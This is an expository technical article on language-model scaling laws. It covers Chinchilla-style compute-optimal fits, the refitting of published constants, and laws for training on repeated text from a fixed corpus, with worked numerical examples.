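# Scaling laws for pretraining on a fixed corpus: between the compute-optimal and the data-limited regime

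## The one-pass scaling law and the problem of a fixed corpus

A scaling law for language models is a formula that predicts a model's average prediction error from the model's size, the amount of text it trains on and the computation used in training. A large training run costs so much that a laboratory can usually afford it only once, so its researchers first train many small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict how a large model will perform. The best-known formula dates from 2022 and is called Chinchilla, after the model its inventors built to test it. It assumes that the supply of new text grows along with computing power. If computing power grows while the text stays fixed, the formula has to be changed, and researchers proposed conflicting ways to do so between 2023 and 2026.

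### Pretraining, tokens, loss and compute

Training a language model usually starts with pretraining, the stage that takes most of the computation. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as learning to predict what comes next in a very large body of unlabelled text. This text, the corpus, is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, and each training step changes them slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the true next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training.

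The loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and expressed in nats. Lower is better, and a loss of 2.3 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of about one in ten for the right token. A fair test measures the loss on held-out text, which the model never saw in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for instance, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set aside 660 million of their 23 billion tokens for this test.

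Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. Kaplan and colleagues also supplied the usual estimate. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find the adjustments takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C = 6ND

The estimate leaves out some smaller computations. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and every count was within 10 percent of the estimate.

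### The law and the best split of a compute budget

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, since nobody can foresee exactly what a writer will put next; Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the "entropy of natural text". The size term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from taking a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text. The constants A, B, α and β are fitted and vary with the corpus and with how the text is split into tokens.

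A compute budget fixes the product of N and D, because ND = C/6. A larger model therefore has to make do with fewer tokens. Putting C/(6N) in place of D leaves a formula with one unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows the size term falls and the data term rises. The lowest loss lies where the slope with respect to N is zero, and setting the derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point one percent more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as one percent more tokens. Solving for N and D gives the closed form:

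best N = G(C/6)^a and best D = (1/G)(C/6)^b

The exponent a is β divided by the sum of α and β, and b is 1 − a. The factor G is the ratio of αA to βB, raised to the power 1/(α + β). This split is what "compute-optimal" means. If α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, so model and data each grow as the square root of compute and their ratio never changes.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt the data from a chart in the 2022 paper and found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which give G ≈ 0.12 and a ≈ 0.51. As an example, with a budget of 1.2 × 10^20 operations, C/6 is 2 × 10^19, and the best model has 937 million parameters and trains on 21.3 billion tokens. Its loss is 2.53, of which the size term contributes 0.365 and the data term 0.347.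 A model four times as large, trained on a quarter of the tokens, uses the same budget and reaches a loss of 2.62, as does a model a quarter of the size trained on four times the tokens.

Dividing 21.3 billion tokens by 937 million parameters gives about 23 tokens per parameter, and the figure practitioners usually cite is 20. At the scale of the Chinchilla model, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give about 20, which agrees with two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used, while the constants in the 2022 paper imply about 70. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found an ambiguity of up to 15 percent in the parameter counts behind the original fit, and showed that the ratio stays near 20 whichever count is used.

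Earlier models were far below that figure. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, so both had between 1 and 2 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad test of exam-style questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent.

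Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing loss on a given training budget. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers often train one well past the compute-optimal point, which Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) call over-training in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. The ratio is also a poor guide to designing the experiments used to fit a scaling law, because runs that all share one ratio can hardly separate the size term from the data term, as Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*.

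### The disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann

Two years before Chinchilla, Kaplan and colleagues had given quite different advice. In their fit the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27, so that ten times the compute should go into a model about 5.5 times larger that reads only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents near one half for both, about 3.2 times each. They suspected that Kaplan's team had gone wrong by using one long learning-rate schedule for every run. (The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers normally lower it towards the end of training.)

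Later experiments did not support that. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then corrected it one step at a time. On one of their two corpora, the exponent for model size started at 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had measured before adjusting for batch size. Counting the operations in the model's last layer, which Kaplan had left out, lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, the opening stretch in which the learning rate climbs, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the decay of the learning rate to each run, Hoffmann's proposed remedy, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and optimizer settings for each model size, with no decay, gave 0.50. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the gap to Kaplan's exclusion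 of the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, from N. Those tables make up a large share of a small model, and Kaplan's models were small. When Pearce and Song trained five tiny models, the exponent was 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without. The two explanations overlap, but in Porian's experiments the parameter count accounts for less than half of the gap. Porian's evidence on the size of each contribution is stronger because it comes from training runs of up to 901 million parameters, while Pearce and Song relied on a simulation and on models below 5 million. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives an older explanation, that the gap came from extrapolating from early, unconverged training. Hoffmann's balanced split holds under any of these explanations.

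### What changes when the corpus is fixed

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. Hoffmann and colleagues state in a footnote that they work in the "infinite data regime", where a run uses fewer tokens than the corpus holds, and they list training on less than one full pass as a limitation of their analysis. Because the model's loss on text it has not seen before measures how well it predicts new text, they could use training loss in place of held-out loss. This substitution fails once text repeats, so Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), who trained models on repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, report the loss on held-out text. The Chinchilla model itself repeated some of its data. Over 1.4 trillion training tokens, it went through its Wikipedia portion 3.4 times and its largest web collection 1.24 times.

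If the model sees each token only once, compute and data have to rise together. The table extends the worked example to ten and a hundred times the compute. In the last column, the corpus stays at the original 21.3 billion tokens, read once, and all the extra compute goes into a larger model.

| Compute (operations) | Best model size | Fresh tokens needed | Loss with fresh tokens | Loss with the corpus held at 21.3 billion |
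|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.94 billion | 21 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 1.2 × 10^21 | 3.1 billion | 66 billion | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| 1.2 × 10^22 | 9.9 billion | 201 billion | 2.13 | 2.24 |

Under the additive law, no model trained on the fixed corpus can reach a loss below 2.16, because the data term stays constant. Even the 2.24 predicted for a model of 94 billion parameters is probably too low. That model has only 0.23 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 from their main fit because their losses were much higher than those of other runs with similar compute. In *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) attribute errors of this kind to adding the size term and the data term. A sum implies that more data helps models of every size equally, which their measurements contradict. Raising the sum to a fitted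 power k cuts the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The formula for the best split keeps its form, but the refitted constants give a different ratio. The additive law is thus least reliable when size and data are far out of balance, which is what happens on a fixed corpus if all additional compute goes into a larger model.

Most languages have long been short of text, and forecasts of when English will also run short depend on how fast training budgets grow. Muennighoff and colleagues note that a compute-optimal model with 530 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes of text. Filtered web text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian is on the order of 100 million tokens.

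A developer in that position can spend compute on the same text again. The number of distinct tokens in the corpus, each counted once, is U, the unique tokens. One complete run through them is a pass, which most of the literature calls an epoch, and R counts the passes after the first. Tokens made from the corpus, whether by repeating it or by having another model paraphrase it, are derived tokens, written D'. Repetition alone gives D' = RU, so four passes over a billion unique tokens make three billion derived ones. The total that the model processes is D = U + D', and the compute becomes

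C = 6N(U + D')

Compute can now grow while U and N stay fixed. The one-pass law does not help here because its only data variable is the total D. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that such laws make the same prediction for a budget of fresh tokens and an equal budget of repeated ones.

The open question is how far more compute can lower the loss of a model of size N on a fixed corpus. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) centres on this question and places it between two limits. In the compute-optimal limit, which the Chinchilla formula covers, fresh text is plentiful and compute is scarce. In the data-optimal limit, the corpus is fixed and compute is unlimited, so the loss is the lowest that any amount of further training on that corpus can reach. The paper defines this second limit separately for each model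 size, and the limit is lower if the model can also be enlarged.

In the worked example, the 937-million-parameter model reaches a loss of 2.53 nats after one pass over its 21.3 billion tokens. If derived tokens were worth nothing, further training would leave the loss there. If each were worth as much as a fresh token, four passes would lower it to 2.39 and endless passes to 2.18, where only E and the size term remain. Barring overfitting, in which a model learns its training text too closely and does worse on new text, the true loss lies within this 0.35-nat range, and the laws proposed since 2023 predict different values.

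## Running the experiments and fitting the baseline

Researchers find where in that range the true loss lies by training models on repeated text and comparing each loss with the one-pass law's prediction for fresh text. In their Compute-Data law, Qin and colleagues express this comparison as a token effectiveness η, which is 0 if a derived token adds nothing and 1 if it is as good as a fresh one. They replace D in the one-pass law with U + ηD' and solve for the η that reproduces the measured loss.

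The estimate of η depends heavily on the baseline, the one-pass law with its five fitted constants. Suppose the 937-million-parameter model made four passes over its 21.3 billion tokens and reached a loss of 2.42. In the worked example, E and the size term account for about 2.18 of that, which leaves 0.238 for the data term. One pass over fresh text would need 2.8 times as many tokens as the corpus to bring the data term that low. The three extra passes were therefore equivalent to 1.8 corpora of fresh text, so η is 1.8/3, or 0.60. If the fit had put E 0.02 nats lower, the same run would give an η of 0.42.

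Chance differences between runs are at least that large. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) sorts the results published by Muennighoff's team into 232 combinations of model size, corpus size and training length. The team ran 214 of these only once. For the other 18, the median spread in loss between runs was 0.027 nats, and three had spreads between 0.17 and 0.36 nats. A baseline therefore needs many runs so that these differences average out.

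### Choosing the grid

The experiments cover a grid of model sizes, corpus sizes and pass counts. Each combination is a cell, and a training run in that cell supplies one loss. The one-pass cells determine the baseline, and the cells with repeated text determine how much reuse helps. The range of tokens per parameter matters as much as the number of runs. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, refitted the one-pass law to subsets of three collections of runs. For large budgets, the law fitted only to runs with 18 or fewer tokens per parameter put the best ratio below 18, and the law fitted only to runs with 22 or more put it above 22. A grid should therefore extend well to both sides of the ratio the experimenter hopes to find.

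Qin and colleagues make each smaller corpus a subset of the larger ones, so that the choice of documents interferes less with comparisons between corpus sizes. Both they and Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measure loss on held-out documents.

| | Qin and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 14 million to 600 million parameters | 15 million to 1 billion parameters |
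| Unique tokens | 30 million to 30 billion | 50 million to 6 billion |
| Most passes | 64 | 16 |
| Training text | Dolma 3 | FineWeb, a filtered web corpus |
| Held-out text | 5 million documents | 1,000 documents of up to 512 tokens |
| Learning rate | Tuned | Same for every run |
| Weight decay | Tuned | Whole grid run at 0.1 and again at 1.0 |
| Runs in the main fit | 356, including paraphrased text | 60 with one pass, 81 with repetition |

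The two teams trained models of similar sizes, but over different ranges of tokens per parameter. Lovelace and colleagues trained their two largest models, of 750 million and 1 billion parameters, for only one pass. Their runs on repeated text stop at 500 million parameters and 800 million unique tokens, and have between 0.2 and 8 tokens per parameter. This is far below the compute-optimal 20, in the region where overfitting is most likely. Qin and colleagues' runs go up to about 160 tokens per parameter. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between the two teams' laws.

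Other teams have designed their grids differently. Muennighoff's runs reach 8.7 billion parameters and, in the most extreme cells, 9,000 passes. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* crosses five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with four corpora of 100 to 400 million tokens. It keeps the best configuration in each of the 20 cells, so its fit describes the lowest loss a corpus allows, not the loss after a given number of passes. Lovelace and colleagues record the loss at the end of training, without early stopping, so their measurements include any increase in loss from too many passes.

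Available compute limits all of these designs. Qin and colleagues used more than 250,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours and could still test only two ways of deriving tokens, on models of modest size.

### Retuning the recipe

The best learning rate changes with model size, and the best weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights at each step to limit overfitting, changes with the number of passes too. An experimenter can retune both for each cell or hold them fixed. Qin and colleagues tried 20 combinations for each cell at 30 million and 370 million parameters, then searched near the best settings at other sizes. Their law therefore predicts the loss of a reasonably well-tuned run, although they did not tune batch size, sequence length or the learning-rate schedule.

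Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0002 throughout, so that runs with different weight-decay settings could be compared without also changing the learning rate. But the fitted constants then describe one particular training recipe, and if that recipe suits small models better than large ones, it will distort the size term.

Li and colleagues found that the best learning rate in their runs was 0.004 for a model of 12 million parameters and 0.001 for one of 1 billion. Using a single rate for all sizes greatly changed the fitted law. Of the options they compared, a fixed rate of 0.001 gave the lowest fitting error, lower than tuning the rate for each cell, so a close fit is not evidence that the runs were well tuned.

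### Fitting the constants

With the losses in hand, the experimenter looks for the constants that bring the law closest to them. Nearly all of these studies follow Hoffmann's method and work with logarithms. The residual of a run is

z = log(predicted loss) − log(measured loss)

so a residual of 0.01 means an error of about one percent, whether the loss is 2 or 5. The fit minimizes the total of a penalty called the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones:

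H(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise

The threshold δ controls how much an outlier can affect the fit. Hoffmann's, Besiroglu's and Lovelace's teams all set it at 0.001. At a loss of 2.5 that corresponds to 0.0025 nats, about a tenth of the typical spread between repeat runs in Muennighoff's data, so most runs should fall in the linear part. Qin's team set it at 0.1, so that most runs fall in the quadratic part. A run that misses the curve by 5 percent counts about 5 times as much as one that misses by 1 percent under the small threshold, and 25 times as much under the large one. Outliers therefore affect Qin's fit much more, which helps explain why removing them matters so much there.

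No formula gives the best constants directly. The usual program starts from a guess and adjusts the constants until the fitting error stops improving. It may stop at a local minimum far from the best answer, so researchers start it from many points and keep the best result. Hoffmann's grid had 4,500 starting points, and Lovelace's team used 324 for the baseline. Qin's team repeated its fit from more than 30 random starts and got the same constants to four significant figures.

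Fitting from many starting points still leaves two problems, which *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) separates. One is that the usual method doesn't show how far its answer is from the best possible fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a slower search that does. It divides the space of possible constants into boxes, computes a lower limit on the fitting error inside each box, and discards any box whose limit is higher than the error of the best fit found so far. On four published sets of runs, the usual method with 3,125 starts gave fitting errors between 2 and 180 percent above the true minimum.

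The other problem is that, even when the search succeeds, very different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. On those four sets, laws that fitted at least as well as the usual answer gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss far beyond the experiments, and these estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146. Agreement between Qin's 30 starts shows that the program reliably finds the same answer, but other answers may fit the runs nearly as well.

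The reuse terms add constants, which the two teams fit differently. Lovelace's team first fits E, A, α, B and β to the one-pass runs, then holds them fixed while fitting the repetition terms. The repeated runs therefore can't change the baseline, but the reuse terms have to absorb any error in it. Qin's team fits eleven constants at once: five for the baseline, three for repetition and three for paraphrasing. The repeated runs then help determine the baseline, which is useful if the assumed shape of η is right but harmful otherwise.

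Both teams estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, resampling the runs with replacement and refitting to each sample. Qin's team refits 200 times and reports the range that covers 95 percent of the results. Lovelace's team refits 250 times but holds the baseline fixed, so its error margins on the reuse terms leave out uncertainty in the baseline.

### Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla runs

The most thorough check of a published baseline is the refit of Hoffmann's runs by Besiroglu and colleagues for the research organisation Epoch AI. They recovered the runs from a chart file, in which each run is a dot whose position gives the model size and compute and whose colour gives the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, five of which they left out of the main fit.

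The published constants fitted these runs badly, for two reasons. Hoffmann's paper rounded β to 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. With 100 billion tokens, that rounding alone makes the data term 13 percent too large. Restoring the missing digits closed most of the gap in fit. The rest arose because the fitting program stopped too early, which a lead member of Hoffmann's team traced to averaging the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. The refit raised E from 1.69 to 1.82 and β from 0.285 to 0.366.

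The same fault made Hoffmann's estimates look far too certain. The program also stopped early during bootstrapping, so the constants barely moved from their starting values. The paper put the exponent a, which sets how fast the best model size grows with compute, between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide and calculated that an interval as narrow as Hoffmann's would require about 600,000 training runs.

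Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, checked this with a different chart from the same paper that shows loss on an axis instead of as a colour. They decoded 115 runs from it and found an interval of 0.045, with *a* near 0.50. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap fit from the finished fit instead of refitting from scratch.

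The correction affected other work, because researchers had used the old constants to weigh the cost of training a model against the cost of running it and to forecast when training text would run out. Besiroglu and colleagues list some of Epoch AI's own estimates among those that may need revising. For training runs of 10^26 operations or more, their refit is compatible with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

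### Signs of a weak baseline

A fitted constant that changes when a few runs are removed is one sign of an unreliable fit. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, β rose from 0.366 to 0.452 and B rose from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error on B of more than 60,000. Qin and colleagues tested for this sensitivity by fitting all 356 runs, then dropping the run with the largest residual and refitting, up to 30 times.

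| Runs dropped | β | Typical error on one-pass runs (log loss) | Typical error on repeated runs (log loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.298 | 0.076 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.371 | 0.062 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.420 | 0.052 | 0.038 |
| 15 | 0.437 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.456 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 0.482 | 0.030 | 0.027 |

Doubling the fresh text cuts the data term by 19 percent at a β of 0.298 and by 28 percent at 0.482. The exponent rises more slowly after the first ten runs are dropped but never levels off. The errors in the last two columns can't be used to decide how many runs to drop, since dropping the worst-fitting runs is bound to reduce them. Qin and colleagues dropped 15, close to the 14 outliers that a standard statistical rule identified, and report a 95 percent interval of 0.40 to 0.47 for β. The value with no runs dropped lies far outside this interval. The interval reflects the uncertainty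 from which runs happened to be sampled, and the choice of how many to drop adds more.

The case for dropping the 15 runs, all from models of 14 and 30 million parameters, is also weaker than it looks. Qin and colleagues describe them as the same class of outlier that Besiroglu's team found. But Besiroglu's five runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, while Qin's 15 had at least about one, since the smallest corpus has 30 million tokens. A stated physical cause is a better reason to exclude a run than a large residual. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) gives one for its smallest-data runs, which ended while the loss was still falling and made the fit unstable when included.

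The constants also depend on model size. Qin and colleagues got a β of 0.35 when they fitted only models up to 60 million or 100 million parameters, and 0.49 when they included models up to 190 million. They write that β is within 0.03 of its full-data value from 60 million parameters upward, but these figures contradict that.

Baselines from different studies differ even more. The last column below gives a, calculated from α and β.

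| Fit | Training text | E | α | β | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla runs | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Muennighoff's C4 runs | 1.90 | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.53 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu | 1.69 | 0.362 | 0.459 | 0.56 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | FineWeb | 1.84 | 0.300 | 0.427 | 0.59 |
| Qin and colleagues | Dolma 3 | 1.35 | 0.283 | 0.435 | 0.61 |

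Part of this variation is real, because text that is easier to predict has a lower loss floor. Lovelace and colleagues ran almost the same grid with the same recipe on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, a subset filtered for educational text, and E was 0.15 nats lower on FineWeb-Edu. E also cannot be compared directly between teams that tokenize text differently.

Much of the gap between Qin's E of 1.35 and Lovelace's 1.84 is probably not meaningful. Both teams extrapolate E from models of 1 billion parameters or fewer, and Qin's 95 percent interval for E runs from 1.0 to 1.6. A larger size term can also partly offset an E that is too low. At 600 million parameters, the sum of the two is 2.02 in Qin's fit and 2.34 in Lovelace's, a gap of 0.32 instead of 0.49. The sum is better determined than either part, at least for models within the range of the experiments.

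An error in the baseline also shows up in the reuse terms. Qin and colleagues note that η absorbs any misfit in the one-pass law and can rise above 1, which would make a repeated token worth more than a fresh one. An experimenter can check the baseline against the study's own one-pass runs before fitting any reuse terms. Lovelace and colleagues did this for the baseline that Muennighoff's team had taken from Hoffmann's runs. It explained 71 percent of the variation in Muennighoff's one-pass losses, compared with 99 percent after a refit, and the error was large enough to reverse the advice on whether to use compute for a larger model or for more passes.

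## Counting repeated tokens at a fixed discount

The simplest way to extend the one-pass law to repeated text is to assume that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before. Muennighoff and colleagues built their law on this assumption and published it in 2023, with a longer journal version in 2025. They replace the token count in the one-pass law with effective tokens, the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss. One constant sets how fast repeated tokens lose value.

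### From a fixed discount to a ceiling

Suppose a token loses a share δ of its value each time the model meets it again. The first pass over U unique tokens counts in full, the second counts as (1 − δ)U fresh tokens, the third as (1 − δ)²U, and so on. After R extra passes, the effective tokens D_eff are the sum of a geometric series:

D_eff = U[1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^R]

The standard formula for such a sum gives

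D_eff = U + U × ((1 − δ)/δ) × [1 − (1 − δ)^R]

As R grows, (1 − δ)^R approaches zero and the extra effective tokens approach U(1 − δ)/δ. The factor (1 − δ)/δ is the saturation ceiling R*, the most that reuse can add, in multiples of the corpus. If each pass is worth a quarter less than the one before, R* is 3, so reuse can add at most the equivalent of three corpora of fresh text.

For small δ, 1 − δ is close to e^(−δ) and δ is close to 1/R*, so (1 − δ)^R is close to e^(−R/R*). Substituting this gives the usual form of the law:

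D_eff = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

When R is much smaller than R*, the exponential is close to 1 − R/R*. R* then cancels out and D_eff is about U(1 + R), the total number of tokens processed, so a few repeats count almost as much as fresh data. When R is much larger than R*, the exponential vanishes and D_eff levels off at U(1 + R*). Training on the corpus indefinitely can therefore do no better than a single pass over U(1 + R*) fresh tokens. At R = R*, the repeated tokens are worth on average 63 percent as much as fresh ones, and a further pass is worth only about 37 percent as much as a pass over fresh data.

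The approximation costs little. With δ = 0.25 and four repeats, the series gives 3.05 corpora and the exponential form 3.21. The law then raises this number to a power of about 0.35, so the data term changes by only 1.8 percent. (The main text of the paper gives the share a token loses per repeat as 1 − 1/R*. The derivation in its appendix shows that this is roughly the share it keeps.)

### Excess parameters

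Muennighoff and colleagues apply the same kind of discount to parameters beyond the compute-optimal size for the corpus. They do so because the one-pass law adds its size and data terms, and therefore predicts the same gain from a larger model whether the corpus holds a billion tokens or one.

Write N₀ for that size and M = N/N₀ − 1 for the excess, in multiples of N₀. The effective parameters are

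N_eff = N₀[1 + M*(1 − e^(−M/M*))]

where M* is a second fitted ceiling. A model no larger than N₀ keeps its full count. The complete law puts both effective quantities into the one-pass formula:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

With one pass and a model no larger than N₀, this is exactly the Chinchilla formula.

### The experiments

The team trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens in total. The text came from C4, a filtered web corpus. They reshuffled the text after every pass and let every run finish even if the loss was rising.

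One set of experiments fixed the corpus at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of passes. For 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal model for one pass has about 7 million parameters and reached a loss of 8.10. The best of the 93 models trained on that corpus reached 3.72, using 20 to 60 times more parameters and passes and around 7,000 times the compute. A model trained for a single pass therefore misses most of what it could learn from a small corpus.

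The other main set of runs held compute fixed. Models of 2.8, 4.2 and 8.7 billion parameters processed 55, 84 and 178 billion tokens respectively. The corpus shrank from run to run, so the models read it between 1 and 44 times. These runs measure how much replacing fresh text with repeated text raises the loss. After four passes over 44 billion tokens, the 8.7-billion-parameter model had a loss only 0.5 percent (roughly 0.01 nats) higher than after one pass over 178 billion. This comparison is the source of the four-pass rule, which says that repeating a corpus up to four times is almost as good as having four times the text.

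The table gives the same models' average scores on 19 language tasks, from grade-school science questions to summarization. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Passes | 2.8 billion parameters | 4.2 billion parameters | 8.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
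| 44 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

The scores are flat up to four passes and fall slowly until 14. Scores for the two smaller sizes are averages over five models each, with standard errors mostly below one point. Each score for the largest size comes from a single model, so it is less certain. Repeating the experiment on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus, gave the same pattern in the loss, but the task scores of the 2.8-billion-parameter models fell slightly by the fourth pass, from 19.4 to 18.2.

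Meta stopped training Galactica, its scientific language model, after 4.25 passes over the data because the held-out loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar rises at the start of a pass in their largest models, but the loss soon started falling again. They concluded that Galactica could have gained from further training.

### The fitted constants and a worked example

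The team first took a baseline from 54 of Hoffmann's C4 runs, with α and β set equal. It has E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353, which makes N₀ about 0.051U, or 20 tokens per parameter. Holding these constants fixed, they fitted the two ceilings to 182 of their own runs and got R* = 15.39 and M* = 5.31. Because M* is smaller, excess parameters lose their value sooner than repeated tokens, so the team advises spending most extra compute on more passes over the corpus. A later refit of the baseline reverses this advice.

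Take a model of 4.2 billion parameters and a corpus of 12 billion tokens, the case in the paper's summary chart. The compute-optimal size for that corpus is about 610 million parameters, so the model is nearly seven times too large. The second formula reduces its 4.2 billion parameters to 2.8 billion effective ones, and the size term is 0.243. With four passes, R is 3 and

D_eff = 12 billion × [1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39))] = 12 billion × 3.73 = 44.7 billion

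This makes the data term 0.261 and the predicted loss 1.869 + 0.243 + 0.261 = 2.373. The same steps for other numbers of passes give:

| Passes | Effective tokens, in multiples of the corpus | Worth of the last pass, as a fraction of a fresh one | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.527 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.85 | 2.373 |
| 16 | 10.58 | 0.39 | 2.293 |
| 40 | 15.17 | 0.08 | 2.271 |
| 100 | 16.36 | 0.002 | 2.267 |
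| No limit | 16.39 | 0 | 2.267 |

Going from 4 passes to 40 takes ten times the compute and lowers the loss by 0.102 nats. Going from 40 to 100 takes 2.5 times the compute and lowers the loss by 0.004 nats, which is why the chart labels repetition worthless at 40 passes.

The formula also comes close to the result behind the four-pass rule. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model, it predicts that four passes over a quarter of the text will raise the loss by 0.7 percent, and the measured increase was 0.5 percent. But nearly three quarters of the predicted increase comes from the discount on excess parameters, because the same model is more oversized for a smaller corpus. The two ceilings jointly account for the same losses, so the value of each depends on the other.

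### Is there one ceiling?

The law assumes that R* is the same for every model size and corpus size, but later fits to other runs give different values. Lovelace and colleagues refitted the formula to their own runs on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and to Muennighoff's C4 runs, each time taking the baseline from the same set of runs. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, 2025) trained 100 ordinary language models on C4 with Muennighoff's recipe, using corpora of 25 to 100 million tokens and up to 800 passes over the data.

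| Fit | Runs | What the fit discounts | R* | Corpora of fresh text that four passes are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Own C4 runs | Tokens only | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Own C4 runs | Tokens and parameters | 15.4 | 3.7 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, exact series | Own C4 runs | Tokens and parameters | 95 | 3.9 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Muennighoff's C4 runs | Tokens only | 23.8 | 3.8 |
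| Lovelace and colleagues | Muennighoff's C4 runs | Tokens and parameters | 38.7 | 3.9 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Own C4 runs | Tokens and parameters | 31.2 | 3.9 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | FineWeb, weight decay 0.1 | Tokens only | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu, weight decay 0.1 | Tokens only | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | FineWeb, weight decay 1.0 | Tokens only | 14.0 | 3.7 |

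The five fits to Muennighoff's runs range from 2.9 to 95, which means that much of the spread does not come from differences in the text or the models. The value of 95 comes from fitting the geometric series itself instead of its exponential approximation, which gives δ = 0.0104 and (1 − δ)/δ = 95. The series matched the 182 runs slightly better, but Muennighoff and colleagues kept the exponential form because it is easier to interpret. In the series fit, a much steeper discount on excess parameters makes up for the milder discount on tokens.

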